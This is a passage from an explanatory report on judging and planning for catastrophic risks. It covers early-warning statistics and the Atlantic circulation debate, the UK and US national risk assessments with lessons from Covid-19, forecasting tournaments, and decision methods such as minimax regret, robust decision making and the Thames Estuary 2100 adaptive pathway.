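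False alarms are hard to count because a topic that has not emerged after ten years may emerge after twenty, and a warning that led people to prevent the harm would look like a false alarm. *Ten years on* found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the topics and more involved in them, but this might have happened without the scan.

For catastrophic risks, missing a real threat is much worse than raising a false alarm, which might waste a few weeks of an analyst's time. Nobody knows how many threats the scan has missed, so finding no threats is not good evidence that there are none.

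### When a system recovers more slowly

Some systems have a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they shift into a different state and do not easily return. A clear lake can turn green with algae and stay that way. Far from the threshold, such a system recovers quickly from a disturbance, like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a steep bowl. As the system nears the threshold, it recovers more slowly, as the ball would in a flatter bowl, and scientists call this critical slowing down.

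A one-line model shows what it does to the data:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here x is the system's distance from its normal state, and ε is a random shock with variance σ². The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of any disturbance that remains one step later. The system loses stability as a approaches 1.

The value of a is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next. The variance follows from a short argument. In each step the old variance V shrinks to a²V and the new shock adds σ², so if V is to stay the same, V = a²V + σ², which gives

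$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

With σ² = 1, a system far from its tipping point and one close to it compare as follows.

| | Far from tipping (a = 0.5) | Close to tipping (a = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| What is left of a 10-unit shock after five steps | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| Steps until half the shock has faded | 1 | 13.5 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Variance | 1.3 | 10.3 |

An observer who cannot push the system and time its recovery can still watch for rising autocorrelation and variance in its ordinary fluctuations.

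Statistical warning signs have appeared before transitions in experiments. In 2012, Lei Dai and colleagues at MIT diluted yeast cultures more and more heavily and found that the populations' fluctuations became larger and longer-lasting before the populations collapsed. Stephen Carpenter's group gradually added predatory bass to a lake in Michigan and saw warning signs more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But these researchers knew a transition was coming, and they could compare the results with an undisturbed culture or lake.

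Without such a comparison, the signs are easy to misread. If a stays at 0.5 but the random shocks become three times as large, the variance rises ninefold, from 1.3 to 12. This is higher than the variance of the system close to tipping, even though the system recovers as fast as before. Short records also make the signs hard to interpret, because an estimate of a from n measurements has a standard error of roughly √((1 − a²)/n), which is 0.12 for 50 yearly values when a is 0.5. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 between one half-century and the next could easily be chance.

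Researchers often test the method on systems that are known to have collapsed. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings objected that studying only past collapses makes the method look better than it is. In their simulations, stable systems that collapsed by chance often showed the supposed warning signs beforehand, because a run of shocks in one direction looks like slow recovery.

### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

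The most contested use of these signs is to predict a collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the currents that carry warm surface water north and return cold water south at depth. A collapse would cool northern Europe sharply and shift tropical rain belts. Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, which is too short a record for a system that changes slowly. Researchers therefore use indirect "fingerprints", such as the sea surface temperature south of Greenland, for which records go back to the nineteenth century.

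In 2021 Niklas Boers found significant warning signs in eight indirect indicators of the Atlantic overturning circulation, based on temperature and salinity. He concluded that the circulation might have moved close to a critical transition over the past century. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that it would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. They assumed that the circulation was moving steadily towards its threshold and extrapolated the trend.

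Maya Ben-Yami, Boers and colleagues soon criticised the date. In 2023 they reported that the way data compilers fill gaps in old ocean records can create false signs of slowing, though the signs in the North Atlantic remained significant after they allowed for this. In 2024 they repeated the extrapolation with different fingerprints and datasets and got dates from 2050 to 8065, so the method evidently cannot provide a date that a government could plan around. Their work does not rule out the weaker claim that the circulation has lost some stability.

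That claim depends on the fingerprints, which Jens Terhaar and colleagues challenged in 2025. Using 24 climate models, they showed that sea surface temperatures do not reliably track the circulation. They instead reconstructed the circulation from the heat passing between sea and air, and found no weakening between 1963 and 2017. If they are right, an analyst could measure slowing in the temperature record perfectly and still learn little about the currents.

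Some researchers base warning signs on physics instead of statistics. In 2024, René van Westen and colleagues in Utrecht simulated a collapse of the Atlantic circulation by slowly adding fresh water to a detailed climate model. They proposed using the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary as a warning sign, and judged that the real ocean was on course for tipping. Model results differ on how far the circulation might weaken. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) found that winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going in all 34 models they examined, even under extreme warming. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) followed simulations beyond 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the high-emission runs.

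The evidence justifies close monitoring and some planning for a much weaker circulation. It does not support a countdown.

### Collapses without a warning

Critical slowing down can be detected only when a system loses stability gradually and people measure it often enough to see the change. Many of the collapses that matter here do not meet those conditions. An asteroid or a nuclear attack can wreck a food system that was recovering well from ordinary shocks. A large random disturbance can also push a system over its threshold while it still recovers fairly quickly from small ones. In 2010 Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen searched ice cores for warning signs before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, found none, and attributed the warmings to chance. Boers later reported signs in a more detailed record, so the case remains unsettled.

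The speed of a change can also be enough to cause a collapse. Some systems could adjust to a given change over a thousand years but would fail if it happened within a hundred, without the gradual loss of stability that the method detects. In the network model of power stations and computers, failed nodes never recover, so there is no slowing recovery to detect.

Statistical methods cannot warn of a new technology, such as a weapon that nobody has built, because there is no record of fluctuations to analyse. Expert scans are the main source of early warning for such threats, although nobody knows how many they miss. In a fast cascade, even a correct warning sign may come too late for people to act on. On the Spanish grid, for example, the final rise in voltage began 84 seconds before the collapse.

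## Estimating risks that have no track record

Officials have to decide how much attention each threat deserves relative to others. Many governments do this by placing threats on a grid of likelihood against impact. The method suits river floods, which happen often enough to count. For an engineered pandemic or a war between nuclear powers, experts have to estimate the numbers by judgement, but on the grid those estimates look as reliable as the figures for floods.

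### How a threat gets onto the grid

The United Kingdom's risk register is the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. It covers 95 risks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Each risk belongs to a government department, which first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. Finally, it scores the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services, and combines these into one impact score. Panels of outside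 experts challenge the results.

The likelihood bands below are current. The examples of impact come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
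| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. In the scenario, half the population falls ill, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* cites 840,000 deaths if nobody slows the disease.

Even for a risk with a partial record, such as a pandemic, the likelihood score depends on which past events the analyst counts. In 2018, officials told the incoming health secretary that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Over five years that comes to 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, in the middle of the 5–25% band. But the score is supposed to describe the worst-case scenario, and only one of those three pandemics, in 1918, came close to it. One such event per century gives 4.9% over five years, just inside the band below.

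### What falls off the grid

Under the 2019 version of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) later published, officials generally did not score events with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. The impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid would fall below this cutoff because it happens about once in 500,000 years, even though it could disrupt harvests worldwide. The cutoff also doesn't account for how small risks add up. A hundred independent risks, each just below the cutoff, together have nearly a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a disaster in any given year.

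The same document lists insufficient evidence as a reason to leave a risk out, although officials keep such risks under review. This makes sense for a planner who needs a number, but it also means the least understood risks are the most likely to be missing.

The top band, at the other end of the grid, has no upper limit. On the 2025 scale, an accident that kills 1,001 people and a pandemic that kills 840,000 both score 5 for deaths. A new disease that infected half the country and killed 30% of the people it infected, as smallpox often did, would kill about ten million and also score 5. In the 2026 matrix, the pandemic that kills 840,000 is in the same cell as a failure of the water supply.

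Causes abroad are hard to place on the register because its scoring concentrates on harm inside the UK. One entry covers a nuclear war that does not involve Britain or its allies. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, an earlier version of that entry, describes a limited exchange between two states, followed by famine as fallout and a changed climate damage food production. In 2026 the entry scores 4 for impact and shares a cell with heatwaves and river flooding. That score may be a fair estimate of direct harm to the UK, but it does not show how much effort a government should put into preventing such a war.

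The 2025 edition also included a disruption to global oil trade routes, with a likelihood of 1–5% and a moderate impact. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz the following year. One event cannot prove that estimate wrong, but the entry was about oil, so it gave planners little reason to think about fertiliser.

The 2019 method also scored only single events, not combinations. Departments did have to name "linked" risks, which share a cause or trigger each other, and "compound" risks, which make each other worse without a common cause, such as a fuel shortage during heavy snow. The UK Government (2025) has since been building a digital tool for analysing connections between risks, and the 2026 guide advises companies to check whether their plans would still work if they lost power and water together.

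When a member of Parliament asked how the register dealt with climate tipping points, the minister, Jarvis, replied in *Climate Change* (2025) that it focuses on discrete emergencies likely within two to five years. The government separately analyses 26 slower, "chronic" risks, including climate change and AI. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation has no obvious place on either list, since it could be a catastrophe but would probably unfold over decades.

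### Planning for the wrong pandemic

According to the *Module 1 report*, the first from the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, British officials consistently described pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived. They had two scenarios for infectious disease in people.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease |
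|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The list included a huge influenza pandemic and a small outbreak of another disease, but nothing in between. Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a parliamentary committee on extreme risks, recalled in a House of Lords (2023) debate that his committee had been told a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. The death toll was about 211,000 by the time of the debate.

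The small figure came from a single past event, the 2003 SARS outbreak, which health workers had contained. The health department used it as the model for every new disease other than influenza. Its scientific advisers had called such an outbreak likely but warned that they could not estimate its likelihood or impact any further. The scenario's score did not reflect that warning. The assessments also repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

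The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about countermeasures. For influenza, planners assumed there would be none, so hundreds of thousands of deaths looked inevitable and planners focused on coping with them. For other new diseases, they assumed that basic contact tracing would succeed, so large-scale tracing seemed unnecessary. No one examined the case in which a new virus spread widely and the country needed far more testing and tracing to slow it.

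No one assessed the risks of the response either. A government board noted in 2022 that the assessments still lacked a full analysis of measures such as lockdown, which contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. In July 2019, about six months before the pandemic began, Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had written that the method did not handle connections between risks well enough. The official in charge agreed that the point was worth exploring.

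Officials had a reasonable defence. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody can plan for everything, that her staff lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios, and that the system relied on adapting general capabilities quickly. Experts across the Western world had also ranked influenza first. The inquiry accepted that influenza was, and remains, the greatest pandemic risk, but objected that officials had left out the alternatives. A coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, although nobody could have predicted its date. Several witnesses nevertheless called Covid-19 an unforeseeable "black swan".

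Planners no longer assume that the next pandemic will be influenza. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission, so a disease carried by mosquitoes or contaminated water would be less of a surprise. But the register still has only one reasonable worst case for each risk, although the inquiry had recommended a range. The pandemic scenario's toll of 840,000 deaths is also close to the 820,000 in the old influenza scenario.

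The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method in 2021, advised the government to set its priorities by impact and the country's ability to respond rather than by likelihood. It is now helping the government test such an approach. This seems the right direction for risks whose probability nobody can estimate, though officials will still need a way to choose which of the many imaginable disasters to prepare for.

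### A longer horizon in the United States

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act required an assessment of events that could set back human civilisation at any time in the next thirty years. It listed severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technology. Several of these would be too unlikely to qualify for the British register, which covers emergencies that might harm the UK within five years.

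The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to report on the assessment within a year and to repeat it every ten years. Within 180 days of the report, the department had to add a strategy for keeping civilians alive through a catastrophe to the federal emergency plans, and then test that strategy in an exercise.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried out the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. Henry Willis and colleagues covered six threats, with AI as the emerging technology, and concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. Human activity drives the threats from pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI, whereas the chance of an asteroid impact or a supereruption stays much the same. Scientists can estimate those two risks from craters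 and ancient ash, but they have no comparable record for the threats that are changing fastest.

The strategy was due in the spring of 2025, after a change of government. By then President Trump had signed an executive order that shifted responsibility for preparedness towards states and local authorities. It also called for a national risk register, focused on infrastructure, within 240 days. If officials completed either the strategy or the register, it attracted little public attention. The law had produced a good assessment, but a report and a deadline were evidently not enough to keep the work going under a new administration. Assessments also follow a ten-year cycle, so the next one is due in the 2030s, which is a long wait for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

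### Asking people to forecast catastrophe

When a risk has no track record, analysts can ask many people to estimate it and study their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading other teams' arguments.

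The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. These were the median estimates for 2100. The rows for AI and nuclear weapons show the estimates of specialists in those subjects.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
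| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The two sides' estimates hardly converged after months of argument, even with prizes for persuasion. The organisers could not score forecasts of extinction in the usual way, because nobody would be alive to receive a prize for a correct one. They therefore also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. This encourages participants to think carefully about the other side's reasons, but it may also reward them for staying close to the majority view.

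A follow-up in 2025 compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both had badly underestimated progress in AI. Across four AI milestones, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached one of these milestones, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

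The follow-up found no clear relationship between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. Someone can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about whether capable AI would kill anyone, so the short-term results don't show that the more worried group was right about extinction.

Surviving another decade would be weak evidence about which estimate of extinction risk is right. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, implies a 99.87% chance of surviving the next decade, and a 6% chance implies 99.21%. Surviving the decade would therefore shift the odds between the two estimates by less than 1%.

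The estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 AI experts, run only to 2030, so researchers will soon be able to check some of them. Spreading points across levels of severity also distinguishes an expert who is sure of moderate harm from one who expects either nothing or disaster, even though both might give the same average. But an open-ended top level has the same defect as the British grid, because a few points for "catastrophic" financial loss could refer to $100 billion or to a ruined world economy. Some experts also dropped out between rounds, and agreement among those who stayed might partly reflect who left. A Delphi study measures expert opinion, so if the experts share a mistake, further rounds will tend to make them more confident in it.

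### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small probabilities usually come from an argument, such as a physical theory or a model of a reactor's safety systems. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the figure holds only if the argument is sound. Let A stand for "the argument is sound" and X for the disaster. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

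A safety report normally gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were flawed. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

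One of their examples is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had left the lithium reaction out of their calculations, so rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

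The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which someone has to guess. A flawed proof that a particle collider is safe does not make the collider dangerous. If the risk would still be one in a billion without the argument, the total stays at one in a billion. So the formula cannot show that a risk is large, only that a single argument rarely justifies confidence in a very small probability unless there are other reasons to think the event unlikely.

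A second, independent argument therefore helps more than extra precision in the first. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing and their failures are unrelated, both fail one time in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk drops from about one in a million to about two in a billion. In practice, two teams often use the same data and have been trained in the same theory, so the gain will usually be smaller.

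Any likelihood cutoff can wrongly exclude an event if officials ignore the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose an analyst rates an event at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the likelihood is really 1 in 50. Allowing for that error raises the overall likelihood to about 1 in 50,000. Officials relying on the analyst's estimate would have excluded the event under the 2019 British cutoff of 1 in 100,000, even though its overall likelihood is above that cutoff.

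### Fat tails

The average of past losses can also mislead when extreme events are common enough to dominate it, a pattern known as a fat tail. Suppose that the chance of a loss greater than x is

$$P(L > x) = x^{-1/2} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1$$

Suppose the probability that a loss exceeds x is 1/√x, for any x of at least 1. Half of all losses are then below 4, but one in a hundred exceeds 10,000. If losses are capped at M, the average is 2√M − 1, which is 19 when M is 100, 199 when M is 10,000, and 1,999 when M is a million. The median loss is 4 in all three cases. The average depends almost entirely on the maximum the analyst assumes, and a short record of small losses gives no information about that maximum.

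In 2020, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined 72 major epidemics since antiquity and found the death tolls so fat-tailed that the historical average was not a meaningful guide. The true average is finite because deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but it depends heavily on the rarest and worst epidemics.

The economist Martin Weitzman took the idea furthest in 2009, in a paper about climate change. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In a common formula its value is c^(−η), where c is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra pound is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. To decide how much to give up now for the sake of the future, an analyst averages this value over all possible futures. Writing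 y for the logarithm of c and f(y) for its probability density, the average is

$$\int e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

As consumption approaches zero, y goes to minus infinity and the first factor grows exponentially. If y follows a normal distribution with a known spread, f(y) shrinks even faster and the average is finite. But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. With that uncertainty included, the normal distribution becomes a Student's t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of y. This is too slow to offset the exponential growth, so the average is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the average finite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that people today should give up almost everything to secure a little consumption in the worst futures.

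William Nordhaus, whose climate model is among the most widely used, objected that the result holds only under special conditions. It disappears if the tails are thin enough, or if the value of extra consumption stops rising at some point as consumption falls. People do not behave as though a tiny chance of ruin outweighed everything else. The same reasoning would also apply to other fat-tailed catastrophes, but a society cannot spend nearly all its income on each of them. Nordhaus added that governments can learn and change course, so a very sensitive climate leads to disaster only if policy also fails.

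Weitzman replied that the infinity was not the main point. Economists can remove it by assuming a minimum level of consumption, but the answer then depends on that minimum, for which there is almost no evidence. He also doubted that a late change of course would work, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

Nordhaus is more persuasive about what the theorem can do, since a government cannot use an infinite answer to set a budget. But his objections do not refute Weitzman's more modest claim that a cost-benefit analysis of a possible catastrophe may depend mostly on an untestable assumption about the extreme tail. Robert Pindyck added in 2011 that if the value of extra consumption has an upper limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more, because moderately bad outcomes may matter more than the very worst. A government therefore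 cannot decide how much to spend on a risk just from knowing that it has a fat tail.

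## Choosing policies when probabilities are not agreed

Suppose a city council has to decide how much to spend on sea defences. Its engineers describe a mild, a middle and a severe future but cannot agree how likely each is. The council can wait, hedge by raising the walls a little, or protect the city fully. These invented figures give the total cost of each policy in millions of pounds, including building work and flood damage.

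| Policy | Mild | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Hedge | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Protect fully | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If everyone agreed on the probabilities, the council could compare expected costs. With probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, waiting has an expected cost of 0.09 × 40 + 0.01 × 200 = 5.6, compared with 11.4 for hedging and 50 for full protection, so the council should wait.

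Without agreed probabilities, policymakers can compare regrets. A policy's regret is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future. For example, if waiting costs 200 in a severe future and the best policy, full protection, costs 50, waiting has a regret of 150.

| Policy | Mild | Middle | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 150 | 150 |
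| Hedge | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Protect fully | 50 | 30 | 0 | 50 |

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is hedging, which never turns out more than 10 worse than the best choice.

The council may not need exact probabilities to choose a policy. If the middle future stays at 9%, each percentage point that moves from the mild future to the severe one adds 2 to the expected cost of waiting but only 0.5 to that of hedging. Hedging has a lower expected cost than waiting once the probability of the severe future passes about 4.9%, and it remains the policy with the lowest expected cost until about 78%. An engineer who puts that probability at 6% and a colleague who puts it at 60% can therefore both vote to hedge, because both estimates fall within this range.

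Suppose someone adds a fourth future, in which the sea overwhelms the city. Waiting and hedging each cost 5,000 in that future, and full protection costs 500, so waiting and hedging each have a regret of 4,500. The largest regret of full protection is still 50, so it is now the choice under minimax regret. That would be true even if the fourth future had a one in a billion chance. If the other probabilities are scaled down in proportion, full protection has a lower expected cost than waiting only when the fourth future has a probability above about 1%. The choice under minimax regret therefore depends on who decides which futures to include.

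The choice also depends on which policies are on the list, which is harder to defend. With three futures again, suppose a contractor offers a scheme with a net cost of 300, 300 and 0. Its largest regret is 300, so the council will reject it. But its zero is now the best result in the severe future, which raises the largest regret of hedging to 60 and leaves that of full protection at 50. The council would therefore switch from hedging to full protection because a scheme it rejects was added to the list.

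### Finding the futures in which a policy fails

Planners can also look for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across many plausible futures even if it is not the best in any of them. In *Shaping the next one hundred years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) of the RAND Corporation developed a method for finding such policies, which is now known as robust decision making. They wanted planners to ask which present actions would serve long-term interests across a vast range of futures, instead of asking what the long-term future would bring.

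For example, analysts might study a country that imports all its grain and stores enough for two months. They start with a policy, here the existing reserve, and define failure as an empty store. They also list the unknowns, which are the share of imports a crisis would cut off and how long the cutoff would last.

A computer then simulates the policy in thousands of futures, with losses ranging from 0% to 100% and interruptions lasting up to twelve months. The store runs out whenever the share lost, multiplied by the number of months, is more than two. If the futures are evenly spaced, it runs out in about 53% of them.

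Next, the analysts work out what the failures have in common. Losing half of the imports for more than four months empties the store, and so does losing all of them for more than two. The analysts can then revise the policy, for example by adding rationing that cuts consumption by a quarter from the first day. With half of the imports gone, the store now lasts eight months, and the share of futures that end in failure falls to 33%. The remaining failures involve long and severe losses, so the analysts can try a larger store or a second supplier and run the simulation again. Ministers still have to weigh the options, since rationing also makes people go hungry in crises that the store alone could have covered.

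The 53% depends on the range of interruptions the analysts chose to include, so it should not be read as a probability. If they had included interruptions of up to two years, the figure would have been 71% for the same country and the same reserve. The boundary of failure does not depend on that range, because losing half of imports for more than four months empties the reserve whatever range they choose. Officials can then debate whether such an interruption is plausible. It should not seem far-fetched after nine months of disruption in the Strait of Hormuz.

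A revised policy can include a way to adjust it later. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve" that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. People who disagree about the cost of clean technology may both accept such a policy, because each expects the adjustment to favour them if they are right. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that planning from a single forecast tends to lead to gridlock when people dispute the assumptions, or to plans that fail when the forecast is wrong.

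### Planning a sequence of measures

Policies meant to last the rest of the century are bound to need changes. An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of measures, with conditions set in advance for switching from one to the next. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues set out a method for designing such sequences in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013).

Planners first find the limit of each measure, the point at which it no longer meets their objective. They define this limit by a condition rather than a date, so experts who disagree about how fast conditions will change can still agree on the limit. Suppose a low sea wall gives enough protection until the sea has risen by 30 centimetres. The wall would be enough for 60 years if the sea rose by 5 millimetres a year, or for 20 years if it rose by 15 millimetres a year.

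The planners then draw a map of possible sequences of measures, like a railway map with places to change trains. A good first measure leaves several routes open, because some are dead ends. If developers build houses right behind the low wall, for instance, nobody can widen its base to make it higher.

Finally, planners choose signposts, the measurements they will use to detect an approaching limit, and take steps to keep later options available. They have to act well before the limit. If a higher wall takes ten years to build and the sea is rising at 15 millimetres a year, work must begin in year 10, when the old wall still looks adequate.

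Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on water management in the Rhine delta and concluded only that it was worth testing further. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) later applied it alongside robust decision making to an invented stretch of the same delta. They judged the two methods complementary, because robust decision making uses simulation to find the conditions in which a plan fails, and a pathway provides an alternative to switch to. They also found that robust decision making leaves analysts with many choices and little guidance on making them. Two competent teams could therefore recommend different plans for the same problem.

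### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used an adaptive pathway for longer than almost anywhere else. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes to block storm tides and very high tides. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and several smaller barriers, it protects about 1.4 million people. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, set out the pathway in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012 and fully updated in 2023.

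The conditions below come from Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), and the deadlines come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. An "extreme flood level" here has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, and heights are above the national datum.

| Step | What sets the date | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier by 30–60 cm | Extreme flood level passes 5.24 m at Southend | 2040 |
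| Choose the long-term option | Time needed to design and build it | 2040 |
| Raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2050 |
| Have the chosen option working | Extreme flood level passes 6.5 m at the barrier | 2070 |
| Have a barrier with locks and a second set of gates | Barrier has to close for many ordinary high tides | 2120 |

The limit of 50 closures exists because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates. Higher upstream walls would reduce closures by letting more tides pass safely. The limit is an average because a single stormy winter can be misleading. The barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14, out of just over 220 closures in its history.

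Four of the seven long-term options have a very similar balance of costs and benefits: upgrading the existing barrier, upgrading it and adding areas to store floodwater, or building a new barrier at either of two sites downstream. The other three add locks and a second set of gates, which the agency cannot justify at the sea levels it now projects. It expects to need these additions by 2120, whichever option it chooses first.

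The agency reviews indicators of change every five years and the whole plan every ten, according to its guide *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first ten-year review covered ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, and the people and property on the floodplain (University of Southampton, *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade*, 2021).

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes that resulted from that review. The deadline for raising the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a long-term option moved from 2050 to 2040. The 2012 plan had favoured two options, but the options' costs and benefits had since moved closer together, so the agency kept all of them open and promised to reassess them by 2030.

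The 15-year change for the upstream walls was based on a simulation. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh modelled many possible futures for the barrier, varying sea level, storm surges, river flow and the quality of flood forecasts. They also included tidal cycles that last several years. The peaks of these cycles could increase the number of closures, and planners who looked only at average sea level would have missed them.

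The plan may already have fallen behind again. The agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review on 6 August 2026. Later that month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The gates were closing more often than anticipated, and closures could reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The agency has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing its options.

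A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. The official timetable puts the decision in 2040, which leaves 30 years before 2070. If London needs the barrier between 2050 and 2060, the agency would have to decide between 2020 and 2030 to allow the same 30 years. The deadline for deciding may therefore have already passed, even though the agency's schedule allows another 14 years.

Cost estimates have also risen. Rosanes notes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the officials put a replacement at £20 billion or more, compared with earlier public estimates of £6–9 billion. With a change that large, the four options may no longer be nearly tied.

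The Thames plan is good evidence that monitoring can change a long-term policy. It also shows why it would be safer to set decision dates from a pessimistic projection than from a central one. Deciding five years too late could leave London without reliable protection, while deciding five years too early wastes some money and gives up the chance to learn more. Monitoring also does not guarantee action. According to an Environment Agency press release, the agency owns 12% of the estuary's flood defences, and Rosanes reports doubts inside the agency that enough landowners will cooperate to raise the upstream walls. Nobody has yet had to make the plan's most expensive choice, so there is no evidence on whether a pathway makes it easier.

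### The value of keeping a choice open

Delay can be valuable when a mistake would be permanent and people expect to know more later. Suppose a government could release a gene drive that would bring benefits worth 20 but has a 10% chance of doing permanent ecological damage worth 150. Releasing it now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose five years of trials would show for certain whether it is harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefits by a fifth. The government would then release it only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 on average.

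This advantage depends on learning and irreversibility. If nobody learned anything from the trials, waiting would be worth 16 − 15 = 1. If the government could recall the gene drive and limit the damage to 30, releasing it immediately would be worth 20 − 3 = 17, and the trials would not justify the delay. Option value is the economists' term for the extra value of keeping a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for building projects that would destroy a natural area.

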